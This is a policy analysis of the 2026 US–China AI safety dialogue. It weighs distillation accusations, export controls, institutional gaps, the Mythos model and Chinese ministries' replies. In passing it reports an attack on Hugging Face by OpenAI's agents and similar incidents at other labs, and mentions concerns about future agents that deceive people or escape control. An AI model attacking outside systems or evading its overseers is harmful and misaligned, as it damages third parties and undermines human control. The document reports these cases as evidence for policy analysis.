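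A larger American lead also may not make China more willing to deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib would still threaten to throttle trade, but to get a pacing deal that binds both countries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, worries that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. McGuire's plan would work only if China felt far enough behind to want a deal, but not so far behind that a deal seemed pointless.

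A recent agreement has partly tested McGuire's prediction that nuclear weapons were probably the only military area in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. In November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the nuclear statement, but an army can keep a human involved and still use AI for nearly everything else, so neither country has clearly given up much.

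### A shared interest in extreme risks

Scott Singer, a fellow at Carnegie, is more hopeful about what Beijing wants. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) appeared the day before the two leaders met in Beijing. Frontier models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. The paper argues that someone could misuse such a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whichever country built it. Singer thinks both sides now recognise this. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's.

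Singer rejects "chips for safety", a deal in which the US would ease chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Rejecting it fits well with the claim about shared interests, because a country that fears AI's dangers will want to test for them even without US concessions. But if McGuire is right that Beijing cares much more about catching up, refusing to discuss chips would leave it with little reason to join safety talks.

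The evidence on this disagreement is mixed. One laboratory's tests show that some Chinese researchers take extreme risks seriously, but they are weaker evidence about the government. The July conference in Shanghai is a somewhat better sign. As Xiao notes, the chair's statement called for stronger cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks. Bessent had described a very similar aim in May, when he said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Both governments had at least named the same danger, though a conference statement is easy to make.

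The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two governments to take up a more difficult subject at their September session. It proposed that they discuss the risk of humans losing control of advanced models and begin talking about how to moderate the pace of development. Both countries also have an interest in preventing a loss of control. But moderating the pace raises the treaty problem again, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind.

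Singer also treats security as part of preparing for the talks. US officials would work closely with frontier developers to avoid revealing trade secrets or national security information, and both sides would withhold some technical details. Officials can probably speak more freely about everything else if they know in advance what they must not reveal.

### Security as a help to safety

One can also argue that protecting models from theft makes AI safer for both countries, partly because it keeps the models from criminals. In May Bessent said the planned protocol should ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A gang that stole the weights of an American model could use it against a Chinese bank as easily as an American one, so China would also benefit if American companies guarded their weights.

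This argument works best for weight theft, and it applies to thieves from any country. Distillation raises a similar concern if a lab copies dangerous abilities and then releases an open-weight model, which criminals can download. In that case the decision to release the model matters at least as much as the copying, and the same danger would exist if the lab had developed the abilities without copying.

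According to Bauschard, Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. McGuire has similarly argued that a larger lead would give the US the flexibility to write the AI rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

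Theft can shorten a company's lead, so better security makes it less risky to spend extra time on safety testing. A company that tests a model for four extra months gives up four months of its advantage. If someone copies the weights during that time, a rival may already have the model, without the safeguards the company was still working on.

Even perfect security might not give developers enough time, though. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety research. A lead of eight months would be too short for that, but the lead McGuire hopes for would be long enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even that lead would be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that making the risk very small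 would take many years of slowdown, and so probably a deal with China. Lifland would reverse McGuire's order by having the US pause AI research to show it was serious, try very hard to negotiate, and work to slow China down only if negotiations failed.

A lead also helps safety only if the country that holds it is willing to give up some of it for safeguards. At the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He treated the lead as a reason against new safeguards, the opposite of what Amodei and McGuire have in mind.

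### Amodei's essays on slowing down

Amodei published the September essay on the 12th, two days after Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude. In it, he proposes that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He stresses how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied. He also wants Washington to block sales of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to Chinese buyers. He calls for action against smugglers and against Chinese firms that use foreign data centres remotely.

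Amodei's essay describes China harshly. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and predicts that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run safety risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". That claim about American companies is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei's main evidence for slowing down is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and he acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

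In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei describes the policy towards China as coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomes the incident channel in a footnote. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

A company can believe, without contradiction, that Chinese labs copied its model, that the US should stay ahead, and that both countries should avoid building something they can't control. But a policy paper from Anthropic describes America's task as largely to avoid squandering its advantage or making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. China would be coordinating from a weaker position, under controls designed to keep it there. It might still agree if it were frightened enough of losing control of AI, but the offer gives it little other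 reason to.

### Bessent's November speech

Bessent has argued for both confrontation and cooperation. In July he raised the possibility of sanctions over Kimi K3. In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 10 November, at a National Committee on US–China Relations gala in New York, he presented the new AI dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

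The plan Bessent described was close to parallel action. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he mentioned the channel for serious incidents. He then said that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China", whose interests would not always coincide. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that the American economic aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple".

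China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation" (Sedensky, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, 2026). The state news agency's account, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned the dialogue and the shared risks but left out the warning about illusions. With a summit a week away, both governments had an obvious interest in keeping the event cordial.

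The speech does show that an American official can be frank about rivalry without accusing anyone. Washington still tightened restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, but the leaders agreed there to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At least in this case, a new security measure did not prevent a new agreement on safety.

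### Public accusations and Beijing's consent

Most of these arguments are much more about policies than about how officials talk. MacCarthy and Schonander, Sheehan and Singer all wrote before the September advisory, and none considers how a public accusation affects the people on the other side. Many security measures need no public accusation, so showing that they are compatible with talks does little to defend the harshest language.

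In July, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio was telling reporters that Xi's coming visit should be "very positive", Under Secretary Jacob Helberg responded to the Kimi K3 allegations by saying that "lying, cheating and stealing is not innovation or 'win-win'", mocking a phrase Chinese diplomats favour. His remark may have pleased people who wanted a tougher policy, but it did not make any model harder to copy. Decode39's *Preparing for Xi while fighting over AI* concluded that Washington was "institutionalising both" engagement and confrontation. That describes American policy fairly, but it doesn't show that the confrontation leaves the engagement unharmed.

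Keeping the two separate also requires Beijing's consent. For the 2024 talks, China put its foreign ministry's North America department in charge and objected strongly to chip controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks, like earlier ones on climate, as a way to stabilise the whole relationship. That precedent is worrying, because China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

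Amodei's September essay drew a hostile response for combining the two policies. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admitted to needing China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, so its reaction may not predict how Beijing would respond to a US government proposal.

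Xiao still proposes an agenda for the talks similar to that of the American analysts. But Xiao thinks real progress probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", while Sheehan thinks the two powers do not need to trust each other. Both could be right about different stages. Officials can compare general approaches to testing while believing very little of what they hear. They would need more confidence before letting engineers from Moonshot or Anthropic explain in detail how their own tests had failed.

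## The case that other obstacles matter more than the accusations

China once suspended climate talks with the US because of a dispute over Taiwan, which shows that a dialogue can collapse for reasons unrelated to its subject. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks on AI ran into the same trouble or turned into "energetic airings of grievances". Theft was only one of many grievances that the two countries could raise.

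People who think the accusations matter little have very different reasons. Some want the talks to succeed but think the obstacles are chip controls, mismatched agendas and weak institutions, which politer language would not remove. Others think that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith whatever Americans say, and that the US therefore has little to lose by being blunt.

At Senator Sanders's panel in the spring, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's State Council, gave a structural explanation for why international efforts have been fragmented. Xue said the risks are very uncertain, technology changes faster than rules, and geopolitics keeps the main AI countries apart. The answer, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, did not mention theft.

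### Export controls

When the Biden administration first proposed talks on AI safety, Beijing gave it "essentially a cold shoulder", according to a former official in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Export controls were one reason. Beijing later changed its mind even though the controls stayed in place. The official thinks Chinese leaders saw little downside in talking and realised that other countries expected the two strongest powers to lead.

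The timing of the 2026 talks seems to fit the export-control explanation better, at least in May. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, according to The Next Web, but none of the chips had shipped when the leaders met.

The events of November fit this argument much less well. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) described a rush of new restrictions in the days before the Shenzhen summit. The Commerce Department was finalising a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and elsewhere, and Congress was advancing several tougher measures. A scandal at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy had led Thorbecke to write that the already faint hopes for the safety talks were gone. MacCarthy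 expected the talks to survive, and the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" the following week.

MacCarthy also suggests why the controls may matter less to Beijing than its complaints imply. Chinese authorities do not want to depend on American chips that Washington could cut off at any time, so they are pushing companies towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei and accepting weaker chips for a while. Beijing could therefore resent the controls without making their removal a condition for safety talks.

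Export controls are also partly tied to the accusations. A Fudan University analysis of the May summit cites a report that Anthropic released during the meeting. In it, Anthropic warned that Chinese labs could get within a few months of American models by using gaps in the controls, overseas computing power and large-scale distillation. This warning makes distillation part of an argument about chips. If such arguments persuade Congress to tighten the controls, and the tighter controls harm the talks, the accusations will have indirectly contributed to that harm.

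### Different meanings of "AI safety"

The two delegations may also want to discuss different subjects. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that in the Track II meetings its author has joined, Chinese participants mostly talk about existing problems, including chip restrictions, registering models with the government, rules on content, copyright, and AI services that imitate people. American participants mostly talk about catastrophic misuse and future agents that deceive people or escape control.

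Chinese and Americans in these discussions can find each other's priorities faintly insulting. Some Chinese experts ask why a country without a basic federal AI law should lead the conversation on safety. Americans answer that California has its own law and that consumer-protection rules already cover AI. But they also say that frontier models create dangers no existing law was written to address.

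This obstacle has probably shrunk. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In November 2026 a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator published a report on frontier AI that, according to MacCarthy, uses Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments. This change came in a year when the accusations intensified, which suggests that Chinese experts were responding more to the technology and to foreign research than to the tone in Washington.

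### Institutions that do not yet exist

In June 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* gave the most developed version of the structural argument. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test frontier models and the people with the power to make decisions are mostly different people.

Most of the US government's expertise in testing AI models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates models under voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot block a release. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The NSA has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for opening a conversation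 with China. Bessent, who leads the talks, has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and his department has rarely dealt with AI.

China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator registers models, its industry ministry sets technical standards, and its security ministries handle cyber threats. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but has neither the technical staff to assess a model nor the rank to direct the agencies that regulate one. No Chinese body combines specialist knowledge of frontier risks with authority over all these areas.

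Asia Society uses the gap to explain why the 2024 talks in Geneva led to so little. Diplomats and White House staff ran the American side, and when the administration changed, no technical agency was in place to continue the work. Asia Society concludes that a leader's endorsement without agencies behind it "produces a channel rather than a process". The incident channel looks like an example so far, because it still had no publicly named staff in mid-November, although the governments may have arranged staffing privately.

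Softer language would not give CAISI legal powers or create a Chinese counterpart. But the roadmap also takes mistrust seriously, and two of its points complicate the case that structural obstacles matter more. It lists distillation and cyber theft among the reasons why AI-enabled hacking is an especially sensitive subject, and suggests that nuclear and biological risks may be easier to start with. It also notes that Chinese researchers want access to the models whose safety they are supposed to assess, a request that can look in Washington like an attempt to obtain American technology. Officials who have just read the September advisory are even more likely to see it that way, which makes the existing problem of access harder to solve.

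### Commitments that may not last, and a preference for larger forums

Many Chinese observers doubt that an American promise will outlive the administration that makes it. Geopolitechs reports a worry that Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement after China had made concessions, and even cite those concessions as evidence that China was failing to comply. The doubt is reasonable, because the Geneva channel lapsed when Trump returned to office, and the former official in ChinaTalk says the new administration began by dismissing AI safety entirely.

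An American promise that might last only two years is still enough for a modest agreement such as the incident line, because China would lose only a channel of communication if a later president stopped answering. China would lose much more if it had delayed its best models in return for an American delay that a later president ended. Doubts about how long American promises will last should therefore block ambitious agreements but mostly not modest ones.

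Beijing would also rather not settle AI governance with Washington alone. It has promoted the UN and its own World AI Cooperation Organization, partly to present itself as a voice for developing countries, and a "G2" with Washington would undercut that. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by aisafetychina, made including the Global South one of three principles for cooperation. Cai also wanted exchanges to be reciprocal, and said China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessments defined by the US alone. According to Tsinghua CISS, some in Washington see the new organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, so the choice of forum has also become part of the rivalry.

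Still, Beijing agreed to a bilateral dialogue in May and a bilateral incident channel in September. Its preference for larger forums seems to affect what it calls an agreement and who else it wants to invite more than whether it will talk to Washington.

### The shock of Mythos

These obstacles don't explain why talks resumed in 2026, since all of them existed in 2025. Geopolitechs attributes the change to Claude Mythos, which could reportedly turn the software flaws it found into working attacks very quickly. Governments often regulate a dangerous technology only after a scare. The Cuban Missile Crisis came before the first nuclear test ban, and the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents.

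Mythos could have given Washington two reasons to work with Beijing. If the US made companies submit such models for review before release, American developers would slow down and Chinese ones would catch up, unless China did something similar. And if the US restricted access to its models while China released equally capable ones, criminals and terrorists could use the Chinese models instead. Amodei thought China was only six to twelve months behind, so both problems could arise soon.

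The dates support this explanation. The Trump administration had shown little interest in safety talks for most of the previous year. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and on 24 April a Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. That was one day after the White House memorandum on industrial-scale distillation, so the accusation at least did not stop the administration from planning to discuss AI. In September, concern about catastrophic risk again put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

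Mythos probably explains Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's. Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had already called for new government talks in January, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, did cite Mythos in May as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. But a summit was coming anyway, and Washington was loosening its chip rules at about the same time, so Mythos was not the only change.

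### The argument that there is little to lose

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Fox News before the Sanders panel that Americans should discuss children's safety, lost jobs and effects on communities, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in doing so. The Washington Post headlined its editorial on the event "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, complained that China was locking American companies out of its AI industry while Sanders offered it a say in how America handles the technology. Sanders had also proposed a ban on new data centres, so these critics associated safety talks with China with policies that would slow American firms.

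McGuire argues more fully that Beijing wants chips rather than safety, partly because of China's record in arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the US hastened the Soviet decline. McGuire also thinks Chinese leaders lack an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first agreements nine months later. McGuire still supports narrow talks. But if Beijing would never accept meaningful limits anyway, accusations of theft could hardly prevent a worthwhile agreement.

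McGuire writes that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue", but the former official in ChinaTalk remembers the Americans pushing for talks and the Chinese resisting. If the official is right, Beijing's early reluctance would be odd for a government that saw safety talks mainly as a way to get chips, unless it was holding out for a better offer.

Talks can also be useful when the other side is acting in bad faith. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials said the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Even if a US diplomat mostly hears complaints about Nvidia, they may still learn who in Beijing understands loss of control. If an accusation ended the meetings, Washington would lose that information.

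The strongest reply to the sceptics is that Chinese scientists were working on extreme risks before the US had made any offer for China to exploit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces this work through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. A small group of scientists began to worry about these risks in the late 2010s. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In February 2025, Yao and others launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

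CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. It does not test models itself, but several members do, including Shanghai AI Lab, which tests them for extreme risks. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing such risks.

Singer and colleagues suspect, however, that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to get a seat in international discussions, a motive distinct from wanting chips but also from deep concern about catastrophe. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), praises China's mandatory checks on models, but these began mainly as a way to suppress politically sensitive answers.

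More recent evidence is mixed. In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. In the autumn it reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, that GLM-5.3 had come out in stages, and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. This is enough to reject the claim that nobody in China takes AI safety seriously, but it does not show that Beijing would hold back a Chinese model to satisfy an agreement with the US, which is McGuire's main concern.

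### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what should help the talks and what should make no difference:

| What the talks mainly depend on | What should help them | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations of theft | Quieter language from Washington | New agreements soon after new charges |
| Export controls | Looser chip rules | New agreements soon after tighter rules |
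| Institutions | Technical agencies with authority on both sides | A channel that works well without them |
| Shocks such as Mythos | A model or incident that frightens both governments | A serious scare that leads to no new contact |
| Beijing's wish for chips | An American offer to ease controls | Costly Chinese safety measures with no such offer |

Accusations and chip restrictions often come from the same people in the same month, so their effects are easiest to tell apart when one increases and the other eases. In the spring of 2026, Washington stepped up its accusations against Chinese companies while letting some of them buy better chips, and the talks revived. This suggests that the accusations were not decisive, but it doesn't show how much of the revival was due to chip access and how much to Mythos. In November, Washington tightened the chip rules and the leaders still reached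 an agreement, so chip policy does not seem to have been decisive either.

The number of meetings is also a poor measure of the damage the accusations do. Two governments with a strong reason to meet will probably still do so after an insult, but tell each other less. If the structural explanation is right, how much officials disclose should depend on who attends and what authority they have. If the accusations matter more, even well-chosen experts with clear authority should become guarded after a new accusation of theft.

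## How Chinese officials and scholars read the accusations

In comments to reporters since July 2026, Chinese ministries have angrily rejected the distillation charges and asked for more dialogue, usually in the same statement. Scholars in Shanghai and Beijing who have written about distillation and the AI talks mostly treat the charges as one part of an American effort to hold China back, and some care more about chips than about the charges. These public sources don't show whether Chinese officials become more guarded in private after an accusation.

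### The official replies

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Tension with Washington had made the conference crucial to Beijing's promotion of its own approach to AI, according to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from Stanford's DigiChina specialist forum. On 18 July the Foreign Ministry said that certain countries and companies were hyping "so-called distillation" to belittle China's ability to innovate, and that their intentions were thoroughly bad, according to *外交部驳斥“蒸馏论”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV. The report did not name the speaker, but it was probably Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, since he addressed the conference's high-level meeting that day.

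The ministry's English account, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting on Global AI* (2026), does not mention distillation. In it, Liu praises Xi's speech and invites every country to join China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. The version most foreign diplomats would have read therefore omits the remark that Phoenix put in its Chinese headline.

The Commerce Ministry responded much more fully on 27 July, five days after US officials accused Moonshot. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the response the same day as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, applied a double standard and were a classic case of "hegemonic behavior" in AI. It promised to take all necessary measures against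 any action that substantially harmed China's interests. It also asked Washington to honour what the two presidents had agreed and to strengthen communication on AI.

The ministry defended the companies by pointing out that Chinese models had come out very soon after the leading American ones, and that some were already ahead in areas such as front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A short gap makes it harder to copy a new American model, but a lab could still copy the previous one. A lab can also lead in one skill while borrowing in others. The ministry's political evidence was stronger, as nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models, which showed that opposition to sanctions was not confined to China.

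On 9 September, the day after the US advisory, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning asked the US to stop making unfounded accusations. She credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reported that she also said she had not read the reports, so her denial was a standing position rather than a response to the advisory's evidence.

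The Commerce Ministry replied late that night, and some English-language outlets carried its statement on the 10th. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI* (2026) provides the statement in Chinese and English. The ministry objected in particular to security agencies issuing the advisory. It accused Washington of tying the interests of a few companies to national security and using "coercive state agencies" to interfere in ordinary business. This objection makes the NSA an even more awkward choice for talks with China.

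The four replies share most of their parts, though only the Commerce Ministry used all of them:

| Reply | Denial | Counter-charge | Alleged motive | Warning | Invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, 18 July | The charge belittles Chinese innovation | None | Ill intent | None | UN talks and a new international body |
| Commerce Ministry, 27 July | No factual or legal basis | US firms distil Chinese models | Hegemony in AI | "All measures necessary" if harmed | More US–China dialogue on AI |
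| Foreign Ministry, 9 September | Unfounded | None | None given | None | More cooperation between the two countries |
| Commerce Ministry, 9 September | No factual or legal basis | US firms distil Chinese models | A monopoly on computing power and data | Countermeasures if the US suppresses Chinese firms | "Constructive and professional" talks |

State media were still on the attack eight days before the September summit. On 16 September the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran a commentary whose title, *技术问题政治化，美国霸权老套路* (2026), calls the politicising of technical questions an old trick of American hegemony. Either Beijing did not expect such language to spoil the meeting, or it thought silence would look like an admission.

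### Denying distillation and defending it

CSET pointed out a tension in the July statement. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, which presumably means Chinese companies do it too.

Taken literally, the ministry's denials are much narrower than the headlines suggested. In July it denied that Chinese companies *relied* on distillation and that they had stolen intellectual property. In September it denied distillation on an "industrial scale". Both denials could be true even if Chinese labs distil American models to some extent.

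The ministry's emphasis also changed between the two statements. In July it put "distillation" in quotation marks and described it as "so-called". In September it defended the technique at some length as a neutral method that helps models learn efficiently and helps poorer countries catch up. It also complained of American threats over Chinese companies' "distillation activities", without adding "so-called". That phrase may only be shorthand for what the Americans had alleged, so it is weak evidence of an admission.

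In its September statement, the ministry also complained that some American AI companies abuse their market position by putting unfair terms in their user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. Anthropic's and the agencies' best evidence is that Chinese labs used false accounts and proxies to break such terms. The ministry did not discuss the accounts or proxies in either statement. It criticized the terms instead, which suggests it may not have been sure that nobody had broken them. English readers could easily miss this complaint because Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the summary that Beijing Review carried, does not include it.

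The charge of a double standard is weaker than the ministry suggests. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so American companies that train on their output have usually not needed to disguise themselves to get it. The charge would hold only if American companies had broken a Chinese company's access rules in the same way, and the ministry named no example.

### Whether Beijing made dialogue conditional

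None of the four replies made an end to the accusations a condition for talks. Mao hoped the US would refrain from them and said in the same answer that the two countries should strengthen cooperation. In July the Commerce Ministry urged the US to stop its "defamation" and threats of sanctions, but did not say what would happen to the dialogue if the US refused.

In its September statement, the ministry said it would take countermeasures if the US acted to suppress Chinese AI companies under the pretext of fighting distillation. Another advisory would probably not meet that condition, which requires action against companies. The ministry did not list cancelling the talks among its countermeasures, although the climate talks of 2022 show that China could still do so. It offered discussions based on "equality, mutual benefit, and win-win cooperation". Chinese officials use these words about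 almost everything, but Beijing could also cite them later as a reason to walk out.

Ministry statements address several audiences. A spokesperson has to defend national companies, and angry language doesn't commit the government to anything. Announcing a condition for talks is riskier, because the government then has to act on it or look weak. Beijing set no condition, which is better evidence of what it wanted than its anger. It wanted the talks enough not to put them at risk over an accusation.

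The Foreign Ministry responded more sharply that month to an American safety proposal than to the advisory. Dario Amodei and other laboratory heads had called for AI development to slow down. On 14 September the spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had combined the slowdown with tighter chip controls, so Guo may have been objecting to the combination.

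By 26 September the Foreign Ministry's tone had changed. A reporter asked why the Americans had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" when they described the results of the summit. The ministry answered that China took the American position seriously and respected the wording, and it invited all sides to discuss the technology and look for consensus, according to the Beijing News report *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). This answer was a little cooler than the account in which both leaders had agreed to use the term. But the ministry was still polite when it could easily have complained, 17 days after both ministries had rejected the advisory.

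### Fudan's reading of the distillation policy

Chinese scholars have more room than spokespeople to explain what they think Washington is doing. The most detailed explanation is *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*, which Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published on 20 May 2026. It presents the distillation charge as useful to American politicians who want a common policy on China and to American companies that want to protect an expensive investment.

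Fudan's analysts see Washington using the distillation issue to unite Congress, the executive and industry behind a single agenda, and their argument starts with the timing of US actions. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, by wide margins, a package of bills on chipmaking equipment, chip smuggling and model theft. The same day, a Senate committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. The White House issued its memorandum on distillation the next day, and the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad.

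They find the companies' behaviour just as revealing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are rivals, yet in early April Bloomberg reported that they had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. The three companies and Microsoft founded the forum in 2023 to work on safety research and good practice for frontier models, and according to Fudan, its public agenda did not include detecting Chinese distillers. Whatever one thinks of the rest of the analysis, this matters for the safety dialogue because a Chinese laboratory that wanted to compare safety methods with its American counterparts would be dealing with a forum that also collects evidence against Chinese laboratories.

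According to Fudan, training a single frontier model in the US now costs billions of dollars, or even tens of billions. If a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply by distillation, the company that paid for the training earns a lower return. American labs have therefore asked the government to protect their position. This motive is plausible, but it does not make the charge false, because a company whose product really is being copied has even more financial reason to complain.

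The analysts devote much of their argument to American double standards. They trace distillation to work that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2015, and note that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built Alpaca and Vicuna using outputs from OpenAI's models. When Chinese companies "follow this same path", the analysts complain, Americans call it theft. They also cite Cursor, an American coding tool whose Composer 2 model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor did not disclose at first. However, Cursor used weights that Moonshot had published and did not covertly distill anything.

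Their better example is Anthropic's treatment of authors. In September 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over some 7 million pirated books. That history makes it awkward for Anthropic to describe the copying of its own text as theft, as Elon Musk pointed out. The settlement has no bearing on whether Moonshot used fraudulent accounts.

Fudan also rejects the idea that copying explains China's progress. It argues that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot pass on a more efficient architecture, and that DeepSeek has developed its own methods for making models cheaper to run on long texts. This seems right, and it is a good reply to the US agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. The analysis also cites popularity figures, such as the more than 113,000 models that developers have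 derived from Alibaba's Qwen, but these provide little evidence of how Alibaba trained it.

Near the end, the analysts predict that American measures against distillation may suddenly raise the cost of the last stages of training and leave a gap in the supply of good synthetic data (training text written by models). Losing access would leave no great gap if Chinese labs took little from American models. This prediction and the phrase "this same path" are about as close as any of these Chinese writers comes to conceding the charge. None of them blames a Chinese company. A scholar at a state university may hesitate to accuse a leading Chinese company in public, so their silence is weak evidence of what Chinese experts believe.

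Fudan's analysts close by saying that "unilaterally defined 'security red lines'" should not limit the development of AI. They object to lines that one country draws for everyone, so a joint statement on negotiated red lines would meet their objection. They never answer Anthropic's argument that distilled models tend to lose the safeguards against misuse, though this is the part of the accusation most relevant to a safety dialogue. They seem to have read the safety argument as a superficial addition to a commercial one.

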